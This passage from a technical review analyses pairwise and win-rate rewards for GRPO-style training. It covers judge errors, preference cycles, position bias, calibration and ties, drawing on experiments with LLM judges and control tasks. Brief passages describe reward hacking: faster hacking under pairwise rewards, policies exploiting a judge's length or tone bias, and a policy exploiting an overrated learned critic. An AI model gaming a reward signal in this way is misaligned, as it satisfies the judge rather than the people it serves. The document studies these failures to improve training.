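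For win rates, the developer wants a tournament. Because the win rates in a group have a fixed total, ext(y) equals a constant minus own(y), the win rate against the frozen policy. The sum in the formula becomes (1 − α) own(y) plus a constant. The weight 1 − α is zero for the true gradient and G/(G − 1) for GRPO. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the win-rate reward in Pref-GRPO as "harmless alone".

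Team-GRPO, the remedy proposed for other group rewards, sets α to 1 by crediting each response with the change it causes in the group's mean reward. If win rates were the only reward, this would stop training, because the mean win rate is one half with or without any given response, so every response would get zero credit.

#### Competition and variety

Some rewards combine a win rate with other terms, such as a bonus for variety. Let M(y, y′) be what y earns from its comparison with y′. Any such reward splits into two parts:

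$$S=\tfrac12\big[M(y,y')+M(y',y)\big],\qquad A=\tfrac12\big[M(y,y')-M(y',y)\big]$$

The symmetric part S adds the same amount to both responses' rewards, while the antisymmetric part A adds to one the amount it subtracts from the other. For an untied verdict worth 1 or 0, S is always one half and A is either one half or minus one half, so only A depends on which response won. A later section explains how ties complicate this. A bonus given to both responses for differing from each other is entirely symmetric. The table gives the weight of each part in the expected update.

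| Method | Weight of S | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the mean reward (Team-GRPO) | 2 | 0 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0 | 2 |

A variety bonus has three-sevenths of the weight it would have in the true gradient when groups contain eight responses, a third when they contain four, and none when they contain two. Adding such a bonus to win rates therefore gives less variety and more competition than the coefficients suggest. The bonus may well be needed, because the win rate itself does not reward variety. If one response is better than all the others, training against a frozen copy of the model keeps shifting probability towards that response.

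Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country. It was rewarded for reproducing that country's spread of answers, partly through a penalty for identical answers within a group. The squared error against the real distribution was 0.197 before training. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.491. The penalty cancels out between two responses, so the model learned to give the most popular answer nearly every time. Groups of eight lowered the error only to 0.179, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.081 with groups of two.

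Open-ended prompts gave a similar result. With a reward that multiplied quality by distance from the other response, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Neither experiment used a pairwise judge, so they support the theorem's account of the symmetric part but don't test its account of win rates, which rests on the algebra.

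### An opponent that keeps changing

Each step has a well-defined objective, but the objective changes from step to step because the opponent changes. Gao and colleagues show that, as a result, an update containing an antisymmetric part need not be the gradient of any single function of the policy.

If every response has a fixed quality and the judge always picks the better one, this does little harm. Yu proves that a policy that produces only the best responses is then stable, and that any other resting point is unstable once a better response has some small probability of appearing. In 3.2 per cent of 200,000 randomly generated cases, however, the probability of the best response fell for a while because a second-best response that was already common gained faster.

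Cycles in the judge's preferences are more troublesome. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. While the policy mostly writes A, response C has the highest win rate. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does. The policy can keep beating its latest copy without getting better. At an even mix, all win rates are equal and the expected update is zero, but a policy near that mix circles it instead of moving towards it.

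*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) treats learning from preferences as a two-player game of this kind. Its method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), looks for a minimax winner, also called a von Neumann winner, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that is the even mix. A minimax winner exists even when no single response is best, so it is a sensible target for contradictory preferences. However, a developer who needs one good answer may not want a model that alternates between three.

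### Frequent small wins and rare large losses

A win rate records how often a response wins and ignores by how much. Yu shows the consequence with a choice between two actions. The first always earns 0. The second earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its mean is

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$$

The second action beats the first nine times in ten, so W is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the update favours it. If the policy takes this gamble with probability p, the gamble's expected result against the policy is 0.8(1 − p), which is positive until p reaches 1. The update therefore keeps favouring the gamble until the policy always takes it, by which point the average reward has fallen from 0 to −1.1.

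For example, a travel planner could learn to name small restaurants from memory. This might make its plan slightly more appealing nine times in ten, but one time in ten send a family across the city to a restaurant that has closed. Training will encourage the habit even if the judge gets every verdict right, because the policy controls whether it names restaurants from memory, not whether a given restaurant is still open.

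Z-scored GRPO fails in the same way, even though it uses the numerical rewards. Yu trained simple policies to choose among five options from rewards in groups of eight. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended on the option with the highest mean.

| Rewards | Scores minus their mean | Scores, z-scored | Comparisons | Comparisons, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
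| Noise with extreme values | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All rewards multiplied by 1,000 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One option wins often but loses heavily | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result for z-scoring fits Vojnovic and Yun's two limits. Suppose a policy picks each action half the time. In a group of eight, the −20 reward is absent 66 per cent of the time, and the gamble's small wins then get full-sized advantages. When the −20 appears, z-scoring limits its advantage to −2.65. The expected update favours the safe action only in groups of more than about 40. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this problem at any group size, but it performed worst when rewards had extreme values or an unusual scale.

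#### Whether win rate is the right target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify. They require that, for a single prompt and pair of responses, the evaluation rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Over many prompts, responses and opponents, it must also weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions are averages of h(p), where p is the probability of winning and h is any increasing function. The plain win rate is the case where h(p) = p.

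The family also includes average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, averaging the log-odds of winning recovers the average reward up to a constant. In Yu's example, the choice of h determines whether the gamble is preferred. Under Bradley–Terry with these rewards as strengths, an outcome of 1 beats 0 with probability 0.73, and an outcome of −20 beats it about two times in a billion. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.66, so soft verdicts still favour the gamble. Averaging the log-odds gives −1.1, which is the gamble's true mean reward.

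But the judge would have to be calibrated at probabilities that few judges can be expected to distinguish. The average log-odds turn negative only if the judge gives the disaster less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning. With a judge that never goes below 1 per cent, the average would be +0.44, which favours the gamble. So the proof supports using win rates when only comparisons are available, but it doesn't make them safe when rare failures do serious harm. In those cases, a separate penalty or an absolute threshold is a more practical safeguard than a different h.

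The right objective does not guarantee good training either. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the source of the preference probabilities, and h. On the dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the trained models' win rates against the original ranged from 34 to 70 per cent, so some runs made the model worse. No choice of h was consistently best, and using the true preference probabilities instead of estimates did not reliably help. The reduction in training loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices did.

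At the three weaker penalty settings on that dataset, the plain win rate gave results between 65 and 70 per cent, while log-odds ranged from 42 to 70 per cent. The plain win rate may have been steadier because a win probability can't exceed 1, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. This advantage did not carry over to the second dataset, where plain win rates gave between 52 and 67 per cent.

### Errors that preserve the direction

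To analyse a judge's mistakes, Yu assumes that the chance q of a wrong verdict is below one half and depends only on the size of the true gap Δ between two responses. The average verdict is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verdict}\mid\Delta]=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\,\big(1-2q(|\Delta|)\big)$$

If the judge reverses each verdict with the same probability e, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The 10 per cent reversals in the Pref-GRPO experiment left 80 per cent of the signal, and 25 per cent reversals would leave half. The randomness of each verdict does not shrink, so with 25 per cent reversals a training run needs roughly four times as many comparisons to estimate the update as precisely as it would with none.

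Errors on close pairs do less damage. Suppose the judge is wrong 40 per cent of the time when two responses are nearly equal and 2 per cent of the time when they differ clearly. Close pairs then keep 20 per cent of their weight and clear ones 96 per cent. Yu says such errors don't change the direction of the expected update. More precisely, better responses still have higher expected win rates and the best policy is still stable, but the update gives small differences less weight. Averaged over many groups, the errors make hard verdicts act somewhat like soft ones, which would be an improvement for the three similar Lisbon plans.

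The protection is weaker when all the pairs in a group are close, because the signal is then small everywhere and z-scoring enlarges the judge's errors along with it.

#### Position bias

Suppose that, with probability β, the judge picks whichever response it reads first, regardless of quality. As with Pref-GRPO's images, this does not consistently favour any response if the order is independent of the responses. Yu concludes that only the variance of the update grows.

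If the order within each pair is random and position decides a fraction β of the verdicts, the signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − β of its size, because those verdicts could otherwise have been informative. On untied pairs, this bias has exactly the same effect as independently reversing verdicts at a rate of β/2.

The condition about order is easy to break by accident. If a system showed responses to the judge in the order they finished, short responses would usually come first, and a judge that favoured the first position would train the policy to write shorter responses. *Reasoning Arena*, where traces also finish at different times, avoids this by randomising the order in which the judge sees them.

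#### Bias about content

None of these results covers a judge that favours a particular kind of response, because its errors depend on more than the size of the gap. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but the judge prefers the long one 51 per cent of the time. Long answers then have an expected result of 0.02(1 − p) against a policy that writes them with probability p. This is small but positive whenever p < 1, so the only stable policy always writes long answers. A stronger bias would lead to the same policy faster. The frozen-opponent objective is the win rate according to the judge, and more comparisons only make the policy follow the judge's preference more precisely.

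### Six control tasks

Yu tested comparisons on tasks with many steps, where the algorithm must assign credit to individual actions. Eight attempts start from the same state. At each time step, the algorithm compares every pair of attempts still running, based only on what happened from that step on. An action's advantage is the average result of its comparisons. The frozen-opponent result also holds at each time step, with a weight equal to the probability that at least one opponent is still running.

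By then the attempts are in different states, so an action can win merely because its attempt was already ahead. Yu therefore trains a critic, a small network that learns from earlier comparisons which of two states is more promising, and subtracts the critic's predicted result. Because Yu has not yet trained the critic on the current batch, this subtraction reduces noise without changing the expected update.

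The six tasks were balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), controlling two simulated robots (Hopper and HalfCheetah) and solving a small grid puzzle (DoorKey). In most experiments, a program derived the verdicts from the task's numerical reward. These experiments therefore measure how much worse training works when it uses only who won, without the effect of any mistakes by an LLM judge.

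#### The 25 per cent test

For LunarLander, Yu corrupted about a quarter of the verdicts in four different ways. The table shows the average final score over ten runs.

| Errors | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent reversals | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |
| First option when unsure | 249 | 263 |

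The theory predicts the contrast between independent reversals and errors near ties. A position bias that overrode clear and close verdicts alike, with a random order for each pair, would amount to independent reversals and should have done similar damage. The simulated bias must therefore have differed in some way, perhaps by deciding mainly close pairs. The score of 250 is no reassurance about a judge whose position bias can overturn clear differences.

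The critic removed the damage from independent reversals on LunarLander. Yu had predicted that it would also help under position bias, but none of six tests with correlated errors showed a significant benefit. On Acrobot, the score with the critic fell from −86 without errors to −142 with position bias, although one bad run out of ten accounts for much of that drop.

#### What training loses without the numbers

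The next table compares methods on the four tasks with the most complete results. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over ten runs. The methods in the first two and last two rows use only comparisons, while GRPO uses the numerical rewards.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1481 ± 162 | 1881 ± 414 | 262 ± 4 | −128 ± 94 |
| Comparisons with critic | 2196 ± 523 | 2114 ± 171 | 258 ± 12 | −86 ± 3 |
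| GRPO with numerical rewards | 1622 ± 208 | 1914 ± 417 | 252 ± 13 | −129 ± 93 |
| Reward model fitted to the comparisons | 2371 ± 690 | 1827 ± 162 | 205 ± 11 | −208 ± 110 |
| Self-play (SPO) | 1310 ± 363 | 2564 ± 688 | 102 ± 47 | −126 ± 94 |

Comparisons did not differ significantly from GRPO on any of these tasks, but this does not show that the two are equally good. Yu set a 10 per cent equivalence margin before the runs, and only LunarLander met it, because results on the other three tasks varied too much between runs.

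The fitted reward model was clearly worse on LunarLander, where it explained only about 70 per cent of the comparisons. Yu's version of SPO compared each attempt with the last 64 attempts and spread the result evenly over all its steps. The experiment doesn't settle whether a broader set of opponents helps, because this version had the highest average on Hopper but the lowest on LunarLander, and it also changed how actions receive credit.

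HalfCheetah gave the clearest negative result. PPO, with numerical rewards and its own critic, scored 4,488, about three times the score of comparisons alone and twice that of comparisons with the critic. GRPO also used numerical rewards and still scored far below PPO, so the loss of reward magnitudes can't explain most of the gap.

Yu also reports that two attempts to get more from the learned critic failed. When a learned model alone supplied the advantages, training improved quickly for about 1.2 million steps and then deteriorated, as the policy found actions that the model overrated. Correcting such a model with the observed comparisons prevented the decline but gave no better results than the simpler critic. An early experiment with three runs per setting suggested that comparisons were less sensitive than other methods to training settings. With ten runs, the claim held on LunarLander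 but reversed on Acrobot, and Yu withdrew it.

Training can work with fewer comparisons. On HalfCheetah without the critic, comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10 per cent of the verdicts and kept 99 per cent of the final score. Giving each attempt only one opponent at every step used 15 per cent and kept 81 per cent. With one opponent, even a middling attempt gets an advantage of 1 or −1, and BRPO has the same weakness because it samples only one reference. With the critic, comparing all pairs at every tenth step kept only 77 per cent of the score on HalfCheetah.

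### An LLM judge for the lander

Yu then replaced the program with LLM judges. In a first experiment that involved no training, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite read 2,046 descriptions of LunarLander attempts and either scored them from 0 to 10, compared them two at a time, or ranked a whole set. The table shows how often each method agreed with the order of the task's numerical rewards, with a tie counted as half right.

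| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a set | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scores. Tied scores account for much of the gap. When the two scores differed, they were right about 63 per cent of the time for Flash-Lite and 61 per cent for Flash. Those pairs are probably easier than average, so comparisons may still have an advantage, but a finer scale would be a fairer test. Contrary to Yu's prediction, the gap was wider for the stronger judge. That judge's scores clustered at the extremes, with 274 descriptions getting 0 and 731 getting 9.

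The judges' absolute accuracy looks low partly because the reward gives a landing bonus only if the engines are off at the end, which the judges weren't told. Their instructions asked for a gentle, upright landing at rest on the pad and for little use of fuel. When one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges agreed with the reward only 62 to 66 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those time-outs, the lander was already standing still on both legs but missed the bonus because its engines were firing slightly. When one of the two landers had crashed, the judges ranked the pair correctly essentially every time.

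#### Training on the judge's verdicts

The second experiment also required the lander to finish on the left half of the pad, which the original reward does not require. At every twentieth step, Flash-Lite ranked the attempts still running. In a check before training, it had picked the left landing in 98 per cent of pairs with one landing on each side.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Non-crash endings on the left |
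|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Reward including the new requirement, PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Correct comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| LLM judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| LLM judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

In the first attempt, every run crashed in every episode. The check had covered comparisons between good landings. But an untrained policy nearly always crashes, so early in training the judge had to choose between two crashes. The descriptions gave no speeds, and the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

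With speeds and leg contact added, the policy learned to finish on the left in all five runs, so the judge had conveyed a requirement stated only in two sentences of its instructions. But the policy landed in 27 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 per cent when a program supplied correct comparisons on the same schedule. Yu had planned to run more seeds only if the landing rate reached 80 per cent, and so stopped at five.

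The judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes had risen only from 74 to 78 per cent, and on nearly equal crashes it stayed at 53 per cent, close to chance. In Yu's theory, errors near ties leave the update pointing in the right direction on average. But almost every early comparison in this task was a near tie, so there were few clear verdicts to outweigh the noise.

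## How consistent and how calibrated LLM judges are

Using win rates or ranks as rewards assumes that a judge can order two responses correctly even if it can't measure how far apart they are. Yu's lander experiments supported this assumption only for pairs that were far apart. The judge did little better than chance when comparing nearly equal crashes.

The same problem affects Sood's evidence that LLM judges are better at comparing than at measuring. He checked GPT-4.1-nano's scores for chat responses against GPT-5's, which served as the standard. The scores were poor measurements, since 61 per cent of them were exactly 0.85 and their correlation with GPT-5's was 0.39. They were better for comparing responses. When GPT-4.1-nano gave two responses different scores, GPT-5 agreed on the order 73.6 per cent of the time, or 82.0 per cent if GPT-5's scores were more than 0.3 apart. But most of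 these pairs combined responses to different prompts, which never happens within a training group.

Sood also ran a smaller test on responses to the same prompt, comparing a base policy with three others.

| Compared with the base policy | Pairs | Tied scores | Correct order when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of it | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| A policy with a "parallel universe" prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
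| An unhelpful policy | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

The judge's overall accuracy of 84.6 per cent comes almost entirely from comparisons with the unhelpful policy. In comparisons with the other two policies, it was right in 4 of 8 cases. Eight pairs are too few to establish that it was guessing, but the overall figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on close pairs. All the responses in a training group come from one policy, so comparisons between them most resemble the comparisons with the clone.

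### How often verdicts form cycles

Checking a judge's accuracy requires a trusted standard, but cycles can be found from its verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues define the cycle incidence rate as the share of groups whose verdicts contain at least one cycle, with ties left out. They use groups of four because larger groups have more chances for contradiction. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one preferred and three rejected responses per prompt, the rate was 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that chose at random for every pair would produce cycles in 62.5 per cent of groups.

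The rate of cycles also depends on the judge's instructions. Under three prompts with instructions to pick clear winners, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 5.7 to 6.7 per cent of groups. The rate fell to 2.3 per cent under a prompt with instructions to declare a tie whenever in doubt. This was partly because there were fewer decisive verdicts to contradict each other, so a low rate doesn't prove that the judge has good judgement.

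*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often a judge's verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and how this depends on the gap in strength between the models being judged. GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models at a time, seeing each pair in both orders. Its verdicts formed a cycle on 3.98 per cent of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.45 per cent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21 to 23 per cent whatever the gap, close to the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give.

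Both judges date from 2023, and these rates are for sets of three responses. A group of four contains four such sets, and if the group has a cycle and no ties, one or two of those sets are cyclic. The rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are for groups of four, therefore correspond to roughly 1 to 4 per cent of sets of three being cyclic.

When the paper averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models. Training can't average like this before assigning advantages, because the responses in each group all answer the same prompt.

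### Deconflicted Graph Rewards

Liu and colleagues use cycles to correct the verdicts before training. They call the method Deconflicted Graph Rewards in the first version of their paper, *Taming the Judge* (2025), and Topological Consensus Rewards in the later version, *Voting with the Graph*.

The method first represents the verdicts as a directed graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and no arrow for a tie. In the earlier example of five responses, A (best) to E (worst), the judge's only mistake is to prefer E to B. That mistake creates several cycles, such as B to C to E and back to B.

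Next, the method looks for the ordering that contradicts the fewest verdicts and deletes those verdicts. The ordering A, B, C, D, E contradicts only E's win over B, so nine of the ten verdicts remain and the graph has no cycles.

Finally, each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The scores are 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, and GRPO z-scores them as usual.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | E |
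|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Deconflicted graph | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| Win rate if every verdict were right | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 | −1.41 |

Deleting the wrong verdict separates B from C and D from E. It also moves every advantage closer to its correct value, except C's, which was already correct.

Finding the best ordering is very slow for large graphs, so Liu and colleagues use a shortcut. It builds the ordering from both ends, placing undefeated responses at the front and winless ones at the back. If no response is undefeated or winless, it places the one with the best balance of wins and losses next at the front. In the example, A goes first, but B and C then tie with two wins and one loss each. If the shortcut picks C, every possible ordering of the rest deletes at least two verdicts, including B's correct win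 over C. Groups of eight don't need a shortcut, since a program can check all 40,320 orderings.

#### Which mistakes the graph reveals

Even a perfect search can't find every mistake. Suppose a judge orders eight responses consistently except for one wrong verdict, which could be on any of the 28 pairs.

| Distance between the two responses in the true order | Possible pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
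| Neighbours | 7 | No cycle, so the mistake is invisible |
| Two places apart | 6 | One cycle of three, in which any of the three verdicts could be the wrong one |
| Three or more places apart | 15 | Several cycles that share only the wrong verdict |

The method therefore catches isolated errors on distant pairs well, but it is weakest on close pairs, where judges make most of their mistakes.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 85 per cent of the verdicts deleted to remove cycles were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts. But the simulated judge was equally likely to err on every pair, however much the two responses differed in quality, and actual judges don't seem to behave like this. Independent errors on 2.3 per cent of pairs would produce Qwen3-32B's cycle rate of 6.7 per cent. Yet it failed to pick the preferred response in 14.3 per cent of comparisons, and ties probably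 account for no more than about 8 percentage points of that. Many of its mistakes must therefore fit a consistent ordering, for example because it overrates one bad response against all the others, and removing cycles doesn't correct these mistakes.

Removing cycles can also hide real disagreement. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, as in the Lisbon example. Win rates give A, B and C equal advantages of 0.58, which is the better choice here. The graph method has to delete one of three equally suspect verdicts, and the remaining verdicts give the three plans advantages of 1.07, 0.53 and 0 in an arbitrary order. Liu and colleagues accept that their method may delete valid information if a cycle reflects genuine preferences.

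#### The effect on training

In the Arena-Hard results reported earlier, the method that removes cycles scored 52.9, and plain win rates scored 51.6. With Qwen3-14B, removing cycles also led to higher scores on the first turn of MT-Bench (8.06 versus 7.58) and on WritingBench (8.56 versus 8.44). With Qwen3-8B and the GSPO algorithm, it led by only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and tied on WritingBench.

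Comparison with HodgeRank is a better test of whether removing cycles helps, because HodgeRank keeps the contradictory verdicts but gives the same advantages whenever a group has no cycle. It scores 52.5, so the gap is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.7.

A further experiment repeated the training with four judge prompts.

| Judge prompt | Groups with cycles | Accuracy | Arena-Hard, win rates | Arena-Hard, cycles removed |
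|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria, clear winners | 6.7% | 85.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| Safety first, clear winners | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Short, clear winners | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Tie when in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.6 | 52.4 |

Removing cycles beat win rates with all four prompts, so the method as a whole probably has a small advantage. But the first row uses the same model, judge and prompt as the main experiment, and both scores are about a point lower, a difference nearly as large as the method's lead.

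The cautious prompt has the lowest accuracy but the best result for win rates. Its accuracy is low partly because the judge declares more ties under this prompt, and the published procedure counts a tie as a failure to pick the preferred response. Declaring a tie on a close pair may do less harm in training than one would expect from the accuracy figure.

*ELSPR* (2025) applies a related idea one stage earlier, using tournament graphs to clean the data that train the judge.

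### Swapping the order of the responses

A judge's verdict on a pair should be the same whichever response comes first. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency as the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. Across 11 judges, consistency was lower on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, than on three easier benchmarks of chat, long answers and summaries. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to a hard question.

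Xu and colleagues train judges to ignore the order of the two responses. For each pair, the judge writes 32 verdicts, 16 in each order, and earns a reward for each correct one. A verdict's advantage is the sum of two z-scores of its reward, one among the 16 verdicts in the same order and one among all 32. Suppose the judge is right 14 times when the better response comes first but only 6 times when it comes second. If all the verdicts follow the required format, a correct one has an advantage of 1.15 when the better response comes first and 2.07 when it comes second. Training therefore reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in the order in which the judge is less accurate.

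Training in *J4R* raised the consistency of CompassJudger, a judge with 7 billion parameters, from 68.9 to 81.1 per cent on JudgeBench. The improvement was similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a new set of 1,483 pairs. *J4R* counts a pair as accurate only if the judge gives the correct verdict in both orders, so consistency minus accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong both times.

| Benchmark | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changes with the order |
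|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, before training | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% |
| JudgeBench, after training | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, before training | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, after training | 45.0% | 35.5% | 19.5% |

Consistent verdicts became more common after training, but their accuracy barely changed. The share that were right went from 71 to 70 per cent on JudgeBench and from 55 to 56 per cent on ReasoningJudgeBench. More than a third of the newly consistent verdicts were wrong.

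This is still a modest gain for a policy trained on the verdicts. When the two responses are shown in random order, the useful signal is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders minus the share it gets wrong in both. On JudgeBench, that difference rose from 29 to 33 points. But consistent errors do more harm than noise if they reflect a preference that the policy can exploit.

Simpler training methods helped less. GRPO on data with an equal number of correct answers in each position raised consistency on JudgeBench to 73.4 per cent. Including every pair in both orders raised it to 77.7 per cent, but took twice as long as the method in *J4R*. Supervised training on verdicts from a larger model lowered consistency to 62.9 per cent.

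### Biases that comparison amplifies

Direct comparison can also amplify some biases relative to pointwise scoring, according to Jeong and colleagues (2025), as cited by Sood. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a flattering tone that adds 0.01 to its score before rounding. A pointwise judge that rounds to the nearest 0.05 could give both answers 0.85, so the tone would have no effect. In a direct comparison that requires a winner, the tone could decide the verdict. This may help explain why, in the earlier experiment from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, pairwise rewards led to faster reward hacking than judging one solution at a time.

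Pointwise scoring avoids this error because rounding hides the effect of a flattering tone, but rounding also hides a genuine improvement worth 0.01. A finer scale would show the improvement but also the bias, and z-scoring could enlarge that bias to a full-sized advantage if the other scores were nearly equal. Pairwise comparison is still better when two answers differ clearly in quality, as with Pref-GRPO's images.

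In *Voting with the Graph*, neither win rates nor pointwise scores gave better training results on every test. With Qwen3-14B, training on win rates gave 51.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.4 for the judge's pointwise scores from 1 to 10. Pointwise scores did better on MT-Bench, with 7.93 against 7.58 on the first turn and 7.39 against 7.10 on the second.

### Whether the judge knows when it is unsure

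Unreliable verdicts on close pairs would matter less if the judge reported low confidence in them, because soft verdicts would then give these pairs little weight. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this on 490 pairs by comparing a judge's stated probability that response A was better than response B with how often A actually won.

| Range of stated probabilities | Average stated probability | Share of pairs that A won |
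|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The judge's extreme probabilities were informative, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly predicted the winner. When it put A's chances at about 69 per cent, A won slightly less than half the time. At the extremes, it was slightly underconfident in verdicts against A and overconfident in verdicts for A. Z-scoring would not remove this miscalibration because it wasn't uniform.

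One can also compute a probability from those the model assigns to the tokens for "A" and "B". These probabilities were much worse, with an average error of 0.27 across the ranges, compared with 0.12 for stated probabilities, and most were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Such a judge's confidence is much the same whether a pair is close or far apart in quality, so averaging its soft verdicts gives nearly the same rewards as counting hard ones. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that judges' confidence substantially exceeds their accuracy.

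Sood's remedy is to learn a correction from a small set of pairs with trusted labels. In the table above, a stated 0.69 would become 0.46. The correction would flatten the middle of the scale, so close pairs would have little influence on the win rates. It can't recover the right order within those pairs, because the judge's answers contain almost no information about that order.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gets a better measure of uncertainty by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If a judge gives A a 90 per cent chance when A comes first but 20 per cent when it comes second, the average is 55 per cent, which shows that the judge can't separate the two responses even though each answer looks confident. Across several benchmarks, this measure was better calibrated than the standard alternatives.

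*SCOPE* then discards the most uncertain verdicts, using labelled pairs to set a threshold that limits the error rate among the rest. With a limit of 10 per cent, the observed error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent, and the method kept up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler approaches with the same limit. The limit is guaranteed only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones. The policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, and its responses may become harder to tell apart, so a threshold chosen at the start could let through more errors later. Maintaining the guarantee would require labelling new pairs as training proceeds.

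## How ties are counted

A judge may declare a tie when it cannot tell which of two responses is better, and a filter such as *SCOPE* may discard a verdict that is too uncertain. In both cases the pair has no winner, so the training method needs a rule for how the pair counts toward each response's reward. The choice of rule matters most when most pairs in a group are tied.

### What a tie can mean

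Two responses may be equally good, for example if they describe the same travel plan in different words. There is then no reason to favour either in training.

The responses may also differ in a way that the judge or its scale misses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a pointwise judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave identical ones to 67 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt. On a set of matched pairs, direct comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and a measure of how often the judgement leads to the right choice rose from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent. Many of the tied scores therefore hid differences that the judge could detect when it saw both responses together.

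Finally, the verdict may change with the order in which the judge sees the two responses. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model (which they call 4B) to argue about moral dilemmas. The model acted as its own judge and compared every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the training method recorded a tie. The researchers also tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality.

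| Judge | Declared a tie | Verdict flipped with the order | No winner in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 3.6% | 29.9% | 33.5% |
| 4B, after training | 8.8% | 38.5% | 47.3% |
| 31B, for comparison | 0.4% | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Most of these ties are poor evidence of equal quality. The untrained 4B judge flipped on 22.7 per cent of pairs even where people strongly preferred one argument, and on 35.1 per cent where they had little preference. For the 31B judge, the figures were 2.6 and 16.6 per cent. After training, the 4B judge left more pairs without a winner, but its accuracy hardly changed on the pairs it resolved both before and after.

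A judge could report some of these cases separately. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists "unknown" or "unclear" as a possible verdict besides a tie, though the judge in that paper must choose A or B. An "unclear" option would help with pairs where the judge can detect its own uncertainty, but it wouldn't catch a judge that confidently picks the first response in both orders.

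### Rules for counting

Half-counting gives each response half a win for a tie. A method that subtracts losses from wins and ignores ties does the same thing on another scale. With W wins, L losses and T ties,

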